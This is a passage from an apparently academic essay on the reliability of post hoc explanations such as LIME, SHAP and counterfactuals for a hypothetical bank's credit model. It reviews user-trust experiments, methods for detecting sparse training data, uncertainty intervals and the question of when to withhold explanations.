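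Even with such a method, refitting may not reveal a lack of data. Suppose the trees' outermost cell contains 50 borrowers, whose outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 around their average of 115. If the bank resamples its records and retrains, that average will typically shift by about 1.4 points. The highest threshold may also move, but it can't rise above £100,000, where the records end. Every refit is therefore flat around an income of £400,000, and every explanation gives extra income a slope of 0. As with the hundred trees that all returned about 115, the agreement between these explanations is no evidence that the bank has data at that income.

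Refitting works better for models that can extrapolate in many ways. Hooker and Mentch's 100 neural networks disagreed much more far from the training data than near it, so the networks' explanations would probably have differed there too. A bank that refits only its trees would miss such disagreement. It would have to compare the trees with its linear model or its network to find that the slope of 0 came from the choice of trees.

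## What failed explanations do to users' trust

If the bank uses its trees, an applicant earning £400,000 gets an accurate and perfectly robust explanation, although no data support her score. Premise 5 is that an inaccurate or unstable explanation undermines users' trust in the explanation, and then in the model. Her explanation is neither inaccurate nor unstable, so the premise does not apply to it. For applicants whose explanations do fail, "undermines trust" could mean that they have less reason to trust, or that they actually trust less.

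If the bank offers an explanation as evidence that its model is sensible, and the explanation misdescribes the model, users should go back to whatever they believed without it. That conclusion doesn't depend on an experiment, but finding out how users actually respond does require evidence, because a user who doesn't notice the failure may trust the model more than before. *No Explainability without Accountability*, by Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, lists both over-reliance and lost trust as unintended consequences of explanations.

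### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

Trust is a user's attitude that a model or an explanation is dependable, while reliance is what the user does, such as following the model's advice. A loan officer may distrust the bank's model but follow its scores because her manager insists. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, measured both by asking people how much they trusted a model and counting how often they revised their own predictions to match it.

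Trust is warranted when it matches how dependable the thing trusted is, and a score can be more or less dependable than its explanation. Under the bank's linear formula, the applicant on £400,000 can trust the explanation of her score but not the score itself. For the low earner whose debt received −3 although it had no effect on her score, the data may support the score well, but the obvious reading of the explanation is wrong.

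Most of the experiments measure whether people agree with a model's predictions. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) call agreeing with a wrong prediction "overtrust" and disagreeing with a correct one "undertrust". These measures are closer to reliance than to trust, and even agreement doesn't prove reliance, because a person may have reached the same answer alone.

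### Predictions for unfamiliar cases

Liu and colleagues tested how people respond to a model's predictions for cases unlike its training data. In one task, people predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, and in another, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The researchers trained one of these models only on defendants aged 25 or older and the other only on those aged 26 or older, so younger defendants fell outside the training data. In a third task, people read a short biography and chose the person's profession from five options. They trained the third model only on biographies of at least 281 characters, so shorter ones fell outside its training data.

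Each task had 1,296 participants, divided equally among six conditions. Everyone judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. Some participants saw the model's prediction with an explanation that coloured the features or words by the model's weights. The models were linear, so these colours should have described them correctly even for unfamiliar cases. But the predictions were worse for unfamiliar cases, as the table shows. The table's figures for people come from participants who had no help from the model.

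| Task | Familiar cases, people | Familiar cases, model | Unfamiliar cases, people | Unfamiliar cases, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Professions | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

In the two tasks about defendants, people agreed with the model less often on unfamiliar cases, and less often with its wrong predictions. In the profession task, they generally agreed with the model more often on unfamiliar cases, although it was less accurate on those cases.

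The results for defendants might suggest that people sensed the model was extrapolating, but agreement can fall without any change in trust. Suppose people are right with probability $h$ and the model with probability $a$, and their mistakes are independent. With two possible answers, they agree with probability

$$ha+(1-h)(1-a).$$

For pretrial release, this gives 54% agreement on familiar cases and 51% on unfamiliar ones, even if nobody sees the model's predictions. A fairer measure of trust would compare the fall in agreement among people who saw the predictions with the fall among people who didn't. For professions, a similar calculation gives 55% and 54%, and that small drop can't explain why agreement rose.

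The experiment also can't show how the explanations affected people's agreement with the model, because no group saw predictions without explanations. But it does show that people don't consistently agree less with a model when it extrapolates.

Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied how much people rely on a model when cases differ from its training data. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), people relied on the model more for these unfamiliar cases, where it performed worse, a result the paper calls surprising. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, report that participants did this because they believed that they themselves did worse on those cases.

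That behaviour may have been sensible. Someone deciding whether to follow a model has to compare it with the alternative, often their own judgment. In the profession task of Liu and colleagues, the model lost accuracy on short biographies but was still about eight points better than people working alone, so a person who rejected its advice would usually have done worse. For young defendants awaiting trial, people alone did about as well as the model, so ignoring it would not have made them less accurate. Whether the extra reliance that Chiang and Yin observed was warranted depends on whether participants judged their own performance correctly.

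A loan officer could behave the same way. If she has rarely met anyone earning £400,000, she may doubt her own judgment and defer to the model's score, even though the bank has no data to support that score. She would then rely on the model most where it has the least data, which is the opposite of what we would expect from premise 5.

### Recognising a wrong prediction from its explanation

An explanation could protect users from a bad prediction if it showed them that the model had relied on poor evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 200 people, using the same five professions as Liu and colleagues. A logistic regression predicted a profession from the words in each biography. About half the participants saw only the prediction, while the others also saw LIME's highlights of the most influential words.

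Each participant judged 19 predictions, five of them wrong. To make it likely that accepting a wrong prediction reflected reliance on the model, the researchers used only mistakes that most of 12 volunteers hadn't made on their own. They scored the difficulty of each biography as

$$d=1-\frac{a-0.2}{0.8},$$

where $a$ is the share of unaided participants who chose the most popular answer, and 0.2 is the lowest that share can be with five options. If 84% agree on an answer, the difficulty is 0.2, and if 60% agree, it is 0.5. The biographies with wrong predictions ranged from 0.1 to 0.66.

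On easy biographies, explanations made people less likely to accept the wrong prediction. The benefit disappeared as the biographies became harder, and for the hardest ones the explanations may have increased acceptance. A reader who is sure that a biography describes a surgeon can see that the highlighted words are poor evidence for another occupation, but a reader who is unsure has nothing to compare them with. The explanations were probably accurate, since the model gives each word a fixed weight, but the reader's own knowledge limited how useful they were.

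A case can be unfamiliar to the model without being hard for a person. People working alone did better on the short biographies than on the long ones, although the model's training data included none of the short ones. A paediatrician may recognise a poor explanation of a child's diagnosis even if the model was trained only on adults. But the loan officer, like the bank's records, probably has little or no experience of applicants like the one on £400,000.

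Users can also reject explanations that are right. In a pilot study with 15 people, Liu and colleagues found that participants tended to disagree with the model when an explanation contradicted their intuitions. One asked why the model treated a violent offence as a sign that a defendant would keep to the terms of release. The researchers suggest that people may restrain themselves after a serious crime because the consequences could be dire. The participant doubted the explanation because it seemed implausible, but an implausible explanation can still describe the model accurately. If users judge only by plausibility, an explanation that credits a score of 420 to an income of £400,000 would raise no suspicion.

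In the main experiments, some participants could explore the model by changing a defendant's details and watching the prediction change. They were more likely than participants with fixed explanations to find the model's help useful, but their decisions were no more accurate. In both tasks about defendants, they were also more likely to name age and race as important, and they made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model.

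The effect of an explanation may also depend on the user. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two studies in which a total of 242 participants judged loan and job applications. They examined 133 decisions where the model was wrong and displayed low confidence. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking less, about 28% copied the wrong answer when they saw a summary written as rules, compared with 11% when they saw attributions. Among people who enjoy it more, 17% copied it with rules and about 24% with attributions. With so few decisions and a p-value of 0.041, this reversal needs replication. The analysis compares two kinds of explanation, so it can't show whether either is better than no explanation.

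### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied users who could not easily check a model's answers. They recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to science and mathematics problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

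The answers came from a language model, DeepSeek R1. Five groups of 25 people each saw them in a different form: alone, with the text the model generated before answering, with a summary of that text, with an argument for the answer, or with arguments for and against it. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after seeing the answers. Unlike the local explanations discussed so far, these texts were not computed from the model's outputs on changed inputs, and they may not describe how the model reached its answer.

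The study defines false trust as

$$\text{false trust}=\frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}.$$

Half of the answers were wrong, so the share of wrong answers that each group accepted follows from its overall accuracy and the share of correct answers it accepted.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
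| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 47.3% |
| Text generated before answering | 76.0% | 55% | 41.9% |
| Summary of that text | 64.6% | 52% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 40.9% |

False trust, as Palod and colleagues define it, was highest in the group that saw no explanation, although their introduction claims that explanations significantly increased it. Seeing an argument for the answer led people to accept 58% of wrong answers instead of 53%, but it increased their acceptance of correct answers much more, so a smaller share of the answers they accepted was wrong.

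Even the rise from 53% to 58% could easily be chance, since each figure is based on about 100 judgments. The study gives better evidence that people struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones, whatever they were shown. The groups judged between 54% and 60% of the answers correctly, while guessing would give 50%. Seeing arguments on both sides reduced acceptance of wrong answers to 47%, which suggests users may be more critical when the explanation includes an objection.

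### Explanations that misdescribe the model

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports an experiment that combined three levels of model accuracy with three levels of explanation fidelity, or how accurate the explanations were. When the model was right 76% of the time, low-fidelity explanations reduced users' trust, while high-fidelity explanations did not.

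This is the most direct support for premise 5, because users trusted an equally accurate model less when its explanations misdescribed it. The support is limited because the effect appeared for the model of medium accuracy, and a model's accuracy affected trust more than its explanations did. The simple explanations in the experiment could lower trust but didn't raise it, so a bank that added accurate explanations of this kind might not gain any trust.

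The paper attributes the loss of trust to explanations that conflict with users' own understanding of how the system works, because users experience the conflict as deception. If so, an inaccurate explanation lowers trust only when it contradicts something the user already believes. The refused applicant has no such understanding of the bank's model, so if the bank tells her that her income was too low when the real reason was her heavy debts, she may believe it.

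Other evidence suggests that users miss inaccuracy when they have nothing to compare an explanation with. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and co-authors in which users saw language-model responses one at a time and rated those with unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones. Inaccurate explanations can therefore lose users' trust, but they don't always do so.

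### Explanations that contradict themselves or each other

A contradiction is easier to notice because the user needs no outside knowledge to see that two statements can't both be true. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. Participants treated contradictions as a sign that the system was unreliable. This supports at least premise 4's claim that users expect explanations to be consistent.

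Kim and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's responses in advance, varying whether the answer was right, whether an explanation supported it and whether the response included links to sources. Each participant saw every combination.

Explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. But when the explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself, people relied on the answer less than when the explanation was consistent or absent.

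The contradictions arose naturally in 3 of the 12 explanations of wrong answers, so the researchers did not assign them at random. Those three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways, such as having answers that were easier to doubt. The comparison also covers only wrong answers, so it does not show whether a contradiction in the explanation of a correct answer would make people reject that answer. If it did, the lost trust would do harm.

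A contradiction within one explanation is also different from instability between two. Theta's explanations were arguments that an answer was true, and an argument that contradicts itself is a bad one. If LIME gives different attributions on two runs, each may look sensible, and a user who sees only one can't tell that they differ. Explanations may even make users less likely to discover such problems, because people in the experiment who saw an explanation were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

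In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) writes that unstable explanations can lower trust, particularly when nearly identical inputs receive different explanations, but the study didn't test that claim. Fifteen people used two simulated loan models, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%, under one of four conditions: no explanation, a list of important features, a more detailed explanation, or an interactive explanation they could question. Average trust on a five-point scale rose from 2.98 with no explanation to 4.22 with the interactive one.

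These conditions varied the type of explanation but not its stability. With only three or four people per condition, even the comparison between types is very uncertain. Sunny also reports that participants accepted the less accurate model more readily when they could interpret or challenge its reasoning. If that result holds, explanations can increase trust in a model that deserves less trust because it is less accurate.

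### Visible conflict and invisible gaps

Users can tell that two explanations conflict if they see both, but they can't tell that an explanation is based on sparse data. An applicant who earns £400,000 gets the same kind of explanation whether the bank has lent to a thousand people like her or to none. If users respond only to failures they can see, conflicting explanations should lower their trust and sparse data should leave it unchanged.

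None of the experiments described here tests this by varying only the stability of attributions while keeping the predictions fixed. Liu and colleagues changed how familiar the cases were, which also changed the accuracy of the predictions. Kim and colleagues compared naturally occurring contradictions on different questions.

A direct test could use the refused applicant on £30,000 and her near twin on £30,100. Every participant would see both applicants, with the same scores and refusals. One group would see attributions of −20 for income and −2 for debt for both applicants. A second group would see those attributions for one applicant, but −2 for income and −20 for debt for the other. The experimenter would also tell half of each group how many similar borrowers the bank had data on, and tell the other half nothing about the data. Trust should fall when the attributions conflict, whatever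 participants know about the data. If the number of similar borrowers affects trust only when participants are told it, then they care about the gap in the data but could not see it from the explanation.

The same test should include two explanations that conflict but are both correct, such as those for applicants just below and just above the £50,000 at which a bank starts to count debt. A user who took every conflict as a sign of failure would wrongly distrust both.

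People who receive explanations seldom see the pairs of explanations that would reveal instability. A refused applicant sees only her own case. A loan officer sees many cases, but two almost identical applicants may rarely arrive close together, and she would expect different applicants to get different explanations. A developer who runs LIME twice on the same case is much more likely to notice the instability. The loss of trust that premise 5 predicts may therefore occur mainly among developers and researchers, while applicants keep trusting explanations that the same comparison would discredit.

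### When distrust should pass to the model

The last part of premise 5 is that users who lose trust in an explanation then lose trust in the model. The fidelity experiment suggests this can happen, because inaccurate explanations reduced trust in the system even though its predictions were equally accurate in every condition. Kim and colleagues found that users relied less on answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. In both experiments, users seem to have treated a poor explanation as evidence against the system or its answer.

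How much a failed explanation should lower trust in the model depends on whether explanations fail more often for bad models than for good ones. Suppose a loan officer thinks there is an 80% chance that the bank's model is sound. If explanations fail in 30% of cases for sound models and 60% for unsound ones, then after seeing one failure she should lower that probability to

$$\frac{0.8\times0.3}{0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.6}\approx0.67.$$

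If explanations fail equally often for both kinds of model, the probability should stay at 80%. Leaving it unchanged would be right if two LIME runs disagreed only because LIME drew different artificial inputs. The officer should then trust LIME's explanations less, but the disagreement gives her no evidence about the bank's scores.

An accurate explanation can give users good reason to trust a model less. A user who learned from LIME that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting" would be right to trust the explanation and doubt the classifier. If the explanation had left out this quirk, the user would have trusted the classifier more than it deserved.

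Missing data should reduce users' trust only in the predictions it affects. If several models fit the bank's records equally well but disagree about applicants earning £400,000, the officer has reason to doubt those applicants' scores, but no new reason to doubt the scores of people who resemble thousands of past borrowers.

In an invented example, 950 of 1,000 applicants are ordinary and 50 resemble few cases in the training data. The model judges 90% of the ordinary applicants correctly, compared with 75% for the officer working alone. For the other 50, the model is correct 60% of the time and the officer 70%.

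| What the officer does | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always follows the model | 885 |
| Never follows the model | about 748 |
| Follows it for ordinary applicants only | 890 |

If a bad explanation of one unusual case made her stop using the model altogether, she would get about 137 more decisions wrong. If she stopped relying on it only where training data is sparse, she would get five more right, provided her judgment is better than the model's in those cases. If she were right about only 55% of the unusual applicants, she should keep following the model for them too, but treat its scores as weak evidence.

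People may find it hard to trust a model only where it is reliable when they have little feedback. Lu and Yin's *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* reports three randomised experiments on how people decide whether to rely on a model without good information about its performance. Participants' reliance depended on how often the model agreed with them on cases where they felt confident. This is reasonable if the model performs about equally well on all cases, but otherwise they learn little about how it performs on cases where they are unsure.

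The loan officer is likely to feel most confident about ordinary applicants, for whom the bank also has the most data. The model will usually agree with her there, and by this rule she will come to rely on it. She may then rely on its score for an applicant on £400,000, though their agreement on ordinary applicants doesn't support that score. If she eventually learned of the mistake, it would do little to reduce her reliance. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Papenmeier and co-authors that people judge a model less accurate when it errs on easy cases than when it errs on hard ones.

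## Detecting an unreliable explanation and warning the user

If a bank warned a loan officer that it had no borrowers similar to an applicant who earns £400,000, she could avoid relying on the applicant's score. The bank has to detect the problem before it shows her the explanation. It can compare both the applicant and the artificial inputs used to produce the explanation with its records. It can also recompute the explanation and measure how much it changes.

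Which artificial inputs to check depends on the explanation method. SLDS LMU lists the points that LIME's surrogate learns from, the mixed records behind Shapley values, the grid points of an ICE curve, and the counterfactual itself. Checking only the applicant would miss many problems, because the explanation of even a typical applicant, such as the student who earns £16,000, can depend on unrealistic inputs.

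### Telling real inputs from random ones

One simple detector is a classifier trained to tell real inputs from random ones. The bank has data only on real applicants, so it makes up the others by drawing each feature at random.

Suppose it has 4,000 records and draws 4,000 random applicants, spread evenly over incomes up to £100,000 and debts up to £50,000. If it divides this range into 100 equal cells, each contains about 40 random applicants. If the student's cell also contains 400 real records, a good classifier gives her a probability of being real of 400/440, or 91%. The cell for an income of £16,000 and a debt of £40,000 contains no records, so the probability there is close to zero. In general, with equal numbers of real and random inputs, the ideal classifier returns

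$$P(\text{real}\mid x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

where $p$ is the density of the real inputs and $q$ the density of the random ones. The bank still has to choose how low this probability must be before it issues a warning.

This method also requires choosing $q$, the distribution from which the random inputs are drawn. The classifier in this example was trained on no incomes above £100,000, so at £400,000 it has to extrapolate, like the model it is supposed to check. If it consists of decision trees, it will treat the applicant on £400,000 like someone on £100,000 and may well classify her as real. Drawing random incomes evenly up to £1 million would cover her, but nine in ten would then be above £100,000, leaving few to help the classifier find gaps in the data at ordinary incomes. With many features, most random combinations look nothing like real people. The classifier can then separate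 real inputs from random ones by a few crude differences and learn little about inputs that are only slightly unrealistic.

According to SLDS LMU, an auditor can also build such a classifier into a deceptive model, like the one Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tested, to find out whether an explanation method is easy to fool.

### Clustering with DBSCAN

DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, looks for groups of records that are close together. The analyst chooses a radius $\epsilon$ and a minimum count $m$. The neighbourhood of a record $x$ is

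$$N_\epsilon(x)=\{x^{(i)}: d(x,x^{(i)})\le\epsilon\},$$

which includes $x$ itself. A core record has at least $m$ records in its neighbourhood. A border record has fewer, but lies in the neighbourhood of a core record. Any other record is noise.

Here are six borrowers, with income and debt in thousands of pounds, a radius of 3 and a minimum count of 4.

| Borrower | Income, debt | Records within 3 | Type |
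|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15, 1 | A, B, C, D | core |
| B | 16, 2 | A, B, C, D, E | core |
| C | 17, 1 | A, B, C, D, E | core |
| D | 16, 0 | A, B, C, D | core |
| E | 19, 2 | B, C, E | border |
| F | 45, 3 | F | noise |

A new applicant counts as familiar if she is within the radius of a core record. The student, at (16, 1), is familiar. Someone at (21, 2) isn't, because the only borrower within 3 of him is E, a border record. The refused applicant, at (30, 5), is 11.4 away from E and further from everyone else, so she is unfamiliar too. But if the analyst widens the radius to 12, E becomes a core record and the refused applicant becomes familiar. Raising the minimum count to 6 at the original radius would leave no core records. The records alone don't show which settings are right.

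Distance also becomes less informative as the number of features grows. If $d$ independent features each run evenly from 0 to 1, the squared distance between two random records averages $d/6$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{7d/180}$. With two features, distances average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so some pairs are much closer than others. With 100 features, distances average about 4.1, but the standard deviation is still only 0.24. A radius of 3 would include almost no pairs, and a radius of 5 would include almost all. Real features are correlated, which makes the problem less severe.

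Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, tested whether distance from the training data identifies poor explanations. They counted a SHAP explanation as good if it was faithful to the model, stable and plausible. They simulated the plausibility judgments. They measured how well distance ranked good explanations above poor ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Distance scored 0.61 and 0.54 on two medical datasets and 0.63 on census data.

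Stradiotti and colleagues also collected human ratings of 1,050 explanations from a model that estimates how likely a football shot is to become a goal. Distance from the training data scored 0.39, so if anything, people slightly preferred the explanations of unfamiliar shots. The researchers' classifier, trained on earlier ratings, did better, at 0.64. It also did better in the simulations, but there its inputs included the faithfulness and stability measurements that helped define a good explanation.

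Despite these results, distance may still find sparse regions, but a bank that warns only about unfamiliar applicants would miss many explanations that misdescribe the model. Checking only whether explanations match the model isn't enough either, because a correct attribution for the applicant on £400,000 could pass that check even though no data support her score.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

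The bank can train several models and see where they disagree, instead of measuring distances. For a yes-or-no outcome, Zhu and colleagues use entropy, which is 0 when a prediction is certain and 1 when it is 50%. They estimate epistemic uncertainty by subtracting the average entropy of the separate predictions from the entropy of the models' average prediction.

Suppose half the models predict a 90% risk of default for an applicant and the other half predict 10%. The average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1, and each individual prediction has an entropy of 0.47, so the epistemic part is 0.53. If every model predicts 50%, both entropies are 1 and the epistemic part is zero.

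It is also zero if every model predicts 10%, whether the bank has thousands of similar records or the models extrapolate in the same way, as the hundred trees did at £400,000.

The four applicants from the discussion of sparse data show how the detectors' blind spots differ.

| Applicant | Real-or-random classifier | DBSCAN | Ensemble of trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns £30,000, between two clusters | detects her | detects her if the radius is small | probably detects her |
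| Earns £16,000, owes £40,000 | detects him | detects him | probably detects him |
| Self-employed, like a dozen borrowers | depends on how the bank draws random employment status | depends on the minimum count | misses her if the trees ignore employment status |
| Earns £400,000 | may miss her | detects her | misses her |

### What a credible interval covers

A bank could also show how uncertain the explanation itself is. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, developed versions of LIME and SHAP that attach a credible interval to each attribution, a range that should contain the correct value with a stated probability. They treat the model's output for an artificial input $z$ as a linear function plus an error:

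$$f(z)=\phi^\top z+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim N\!\left(0,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right).$$

The vector $\phi$ contains the attributions, and the weight $\pi_x(z)$ allows larger errors for inputs that count for less. Given the artificial inputs and the model's outputs, the average value of $\phi$ is the ordinary LIME or SHAP explanation, and its covariance is

$$\sigma^2\,(Z^\top \Pi Z+I)^{-1},$$

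where $Z$ lists the artificial inputs and $\Pi$ their weights. Each extra artificial input adds to $Z^\top \Pi Z$ and so narrows the intervals. Halving an interval takes about four times as many inputs. If 200 give a width of 0.10, a width of 0.05 needs about 600 more. The number needed varies a lot between cases. For images of the handwritten digit 4, it ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest target and from 200 to 20,000 at tighter ones.

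Slack and colleagues computed 95% intervals from 100 artificial inputs and checked how often they contained the correct attribution, which they defined as the one the same method gives with 10,000 artificial inputs. The LIME intervals contained it between 91.4% and 97.2% of the time, depending on the dataset, and the SHAP intervals between 87.9% and 98.4%. The test therefore shows that the intervals predict the attribution the method would settle on with more artificial inputs, but not whether data support that attribution.

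These formulas do not include the number or location of the training records. Suppose LIME explains the score of the applicant on £400,000 by varying only her income. The bank's trees, linear model and ReLU network are all straight or flat there, so a straight line fits each of them perfectly. The interval for the slope therefore has almost no width, but it is centred on a different value for each model. This means the intervals can be narrowest where there are no data, and a user who saw any one of them would think the effect of income was almost certain.

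The error term $\varepsilon$ is more useful than the uncertainty about $\phi$ for finding explanations that misdescribe the model. With unlimited artificial inputs, that uncertainty falls to zero, but the estimated error approaches the surrogate's actual error. If a bank's model counts debt only for applicants who earn more than £50,000, LIME's coefficient for debt can be precise but wrong for a low earner. A large estimated error would warn the user that a straight line fits the model badly near that applicant.

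*Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access* argues that these intervals handle misfit poorly because they treat it as random noise. In this paper, Ahn, Grana and colleagues (2023) assume that the analyst can't query the model and has only a fixed list of inputs and outputs. They fit a curve to the listed inputs closest to the one being explained, refit it on perhaps 1,000 random subsets of those neighbours, and report the range of the middle 95% of the slopes.

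These intervals do depend on how many real inputs lie nearby but, as with other explainers that learn from data, those inputs don't need recorded outcomes. For the intervals to reflect a lack of repayment records, the bank would have to vary the model itself, as with the earlier ranges from Gaussian processes.

### Withholding the explanation

Zhu and colleagues propose using uncertainty to decide whether to explain a prediction and how. If epistemic uncertainty is high, their procedure withholds both attributions and counterfactuals and tells the user that the model lacks training in that region. Otherwise, the choice depends on aleatoric uncertainty. The procedure gives an attribution where the classes are well separated and a counterfactual where they are mixed. Zhu and colleagues reason that attributions are less stable in mixed regions and that a case with the other outcome is likely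 to be close.

Their main estimate of epistemic uncertainty comes from the nearest training examples. Each neighbour contributes evidence for its own class, and distant neighbours contribute less. Any remaining weight goes to sets of classes that the evidence can't tell apart:

$$\text{epistemic uncertainty}=\sum_{A} m(A)\log_2|A|,$$

where $m(A)$ is the weight on the set $A$ and $|A|$ is the number of classes in it. If neighbours settle only 0.3 of the weight between "repays" and "defaults", the other 0.7 stays on the pair, and the uncertainty is $0.7\times\log_2 2=0.7$. Close neighbours that disagree leave little weight on the pair, so they count towards aleatoric uncertainty instead. The estimate should flag the applicant on £400,000, whom the trees miss, but it relies on distance and so has the same trouble with many features.

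To test the choice of counterfactuals, Zhu and colleagues trained nearest-neighbour classifiers on ten datasets of 150 to 596 records. For each test input, they took the nearest training example with a different label as the counterfactual. They then correlated the distance between the two with three estimates of aleatoric uncertainty. They repeated the experiment 100 times.

| Estimate of aleatoric uncertainty | Correlations with the distance to the counterfactual |
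|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | −0.89 to −0.45 |
| Distance to the centre of each class | −0.73 to −0.04 |
| Random forest | −0.69 to 0.30 |

Counterfactuals were generally closer where classes were more mixed. This is nearly true by definition for the nearest-neighbour estimate, which is high when nearby examples have different labels. The random forest estimate is a more independent check, and its correlation was positive on two datasets.

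Using the nearest example with a different label as a counterfactual avoids unrealistic advice because the example is a real case. But in the regions where this method is recommended, the model may not predict that label for the example. The nearest past borrower who repaid might be someone the bank's current model would refuse, so becoming like him wouldn't get a refused applicant the loan. The bank can avoid this by running the model on each candidate counterfactual and keeping only those it would accept.

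There is less evidence for withholding explanations. Zhu and colleagues plotted how many explanations different thresholds would remove, but they illustrated the benefit with only the two cases described earlier, an outlying glass sample and an unusual digit. They trained the digit network on 2,000 of the 60,000 available images so that it wouldn't perform too well. They did not measure whether the withheld explanations were less accurate than the others, or whether users were better off without them. Mikriukov and colleagues, however, found that withholding the most uncertain cases usually made the remaining explanations more stable.

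### Applicants who would get no explanation

People in sparse regions often belong to small groups, so withholding unreliable explanations could leave them without the explanations that others receive. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are self-employed, and the bank withholds explanations from the 50 applicants with the highest uncertainty. If 40 of those 50 are self-employed, 40% of the self-employed get no explanation, compared with about 1% of everyone else. Zhu and colleagues did not examine which people their procedure would affect.

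The detector's settings can create such a difference. If DBSCAN's distance setting separates the self-employed from other borrowers, a dozen similar self-employed borrowers could form a cluster at a minimum count of 4 but would all be noise at 20. An analyst who sets the count high to avoid missing sparse regions would classify the whole group as unfamiliar.

Withholding an explanation can also harm the applicant, since the explanation may correctly describe the model. If the model refused a self-employed applicant because of her employment status, and the bank had only a dozen such borrowers, the explanation would give her good grounds to contest the decision, and withholding it would protect the bank more than her.

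The objection is strongest when the bank withholds the explanation but keeps the decision. Stradiotti and colleagues also withhold the prediction and pass the case to a person. They note that regulations can require an explanation. Human review helps only if the reviewer knows something the model doesn't, such as how to read a self-employed person's accounts. It can also make people in small groups wait longer.

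The bank could instead present the attribution as a description of its own formula, state how few similar borrowers it has on record, and avoid claims about who repays. It could also add a counterfactual from a region where it has more data. For example, it could tell someone who earns £16,000 and owes £40,000 how it would score him if he owed £1,000, since it has hundreds of records of such borrowers. The warnings also show the bank where it needs more data, although it would have to lend to some self-employed people to learn whether they repay.

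### Whether warnings help users

A warning helps the officer only if it is right often enough. In the earlier example, always following the model gave 885 correct decisions out of 1,000, and ignoring it only for the 50 unusual applicants gave 890. Suppose a detector finds 40 of those 50 but also flags 10% of the 950 ordinary applicants. If the officer ignores the model for everyone flagged, she gains four correct decisions among the unusual applicants but loses about 14 among the ordinary ones, ending with about 875. A detector that finds 40 of the unusual applicants helps only if it flags fewer than 27 ordinary ones, or about 3%.

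Experiments are needed to find out whether people respond sensibly to displayed uncertainty. Slack and colleagues ran a study with 31 people, but it tested whether their method found the important parts of an image, and the participants never saw the uncertainty intervals.

In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) asked 196 participants to judge models that recognise handwritten digits. All of them saw accuracy figures, and 100 also saw Unsupervised DeepView, a map of the whole dataset that marks certain and uncertain images and shows examples of each. These 100 compared two models with the same stated accuracy, one of which had far more images marked uncertain. They trusted the more certain model more, rating it 2.91 and the other 3.51 on a six-point scale where lower means more trust.

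Newen and colleagues conclude that the display helps people calibrate their trust. The display clearly affected trust, but the less uncertain model also marked more sensible images as uncertain, so the study can't separate the effect of the number of uncertain points from the effect of which images were marked. When asked what they had used, 36 participants named the number of uncertain points and 29 named the individual images. People who mainly count uncertain points could trust an overconfident model more than one that reports its uncertainty accurately.

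The display did not significantly change people's satisfaction with the explanations or their trust in them, compared with accuracy figures alone. Mistrust was 0.26 points higher with the display on a seven-point scale. The paper reports this difference as significant, although the p-value was 0.070 and its own threshold was 0.05. Participants found the coloured background, which used white for areas without data, the most confusing part of the display. It was also the part closest to a warning about sparse data. The study did not separately test how people judged predictions in areas without data.

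In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 236 people to see a model's house-price predictions with no explanation, SHAP attributions, a single counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. The counterfactuals described changes that would lower the predicted price by €50,000. The "interval" is a range of feature values that would change the prediction, such as a range of floor areas, and not a measure of uncertainty.

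In the first 20 trials, people who saw intervals estimated the true price significantly better than those who saw no explanation. The other two kinds of explanation had no significant effect. In the next 20 trials, participants predicted both the true price and the model's output without help, and no group did better than another. In the last 30, they chose between their own estimate and the model's. The interval group chose the model's estimate significantly more often than the group without explanations when all ten of the house's features were visible, but not when three were hidden.

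Following the model was often sensible, because participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. But Röber and colleagues didn't vary the model's accuracy, so they can't say whether people who saw intervals would have relied on a poor model just as much. Hiding three features also differs from having little training data on similar houses, because participants could see that the features were missing but wouldn't notice a gap in the training data unless someone pointed it out. The study didn't include such a warning or separately test houses for which the model had little training data.
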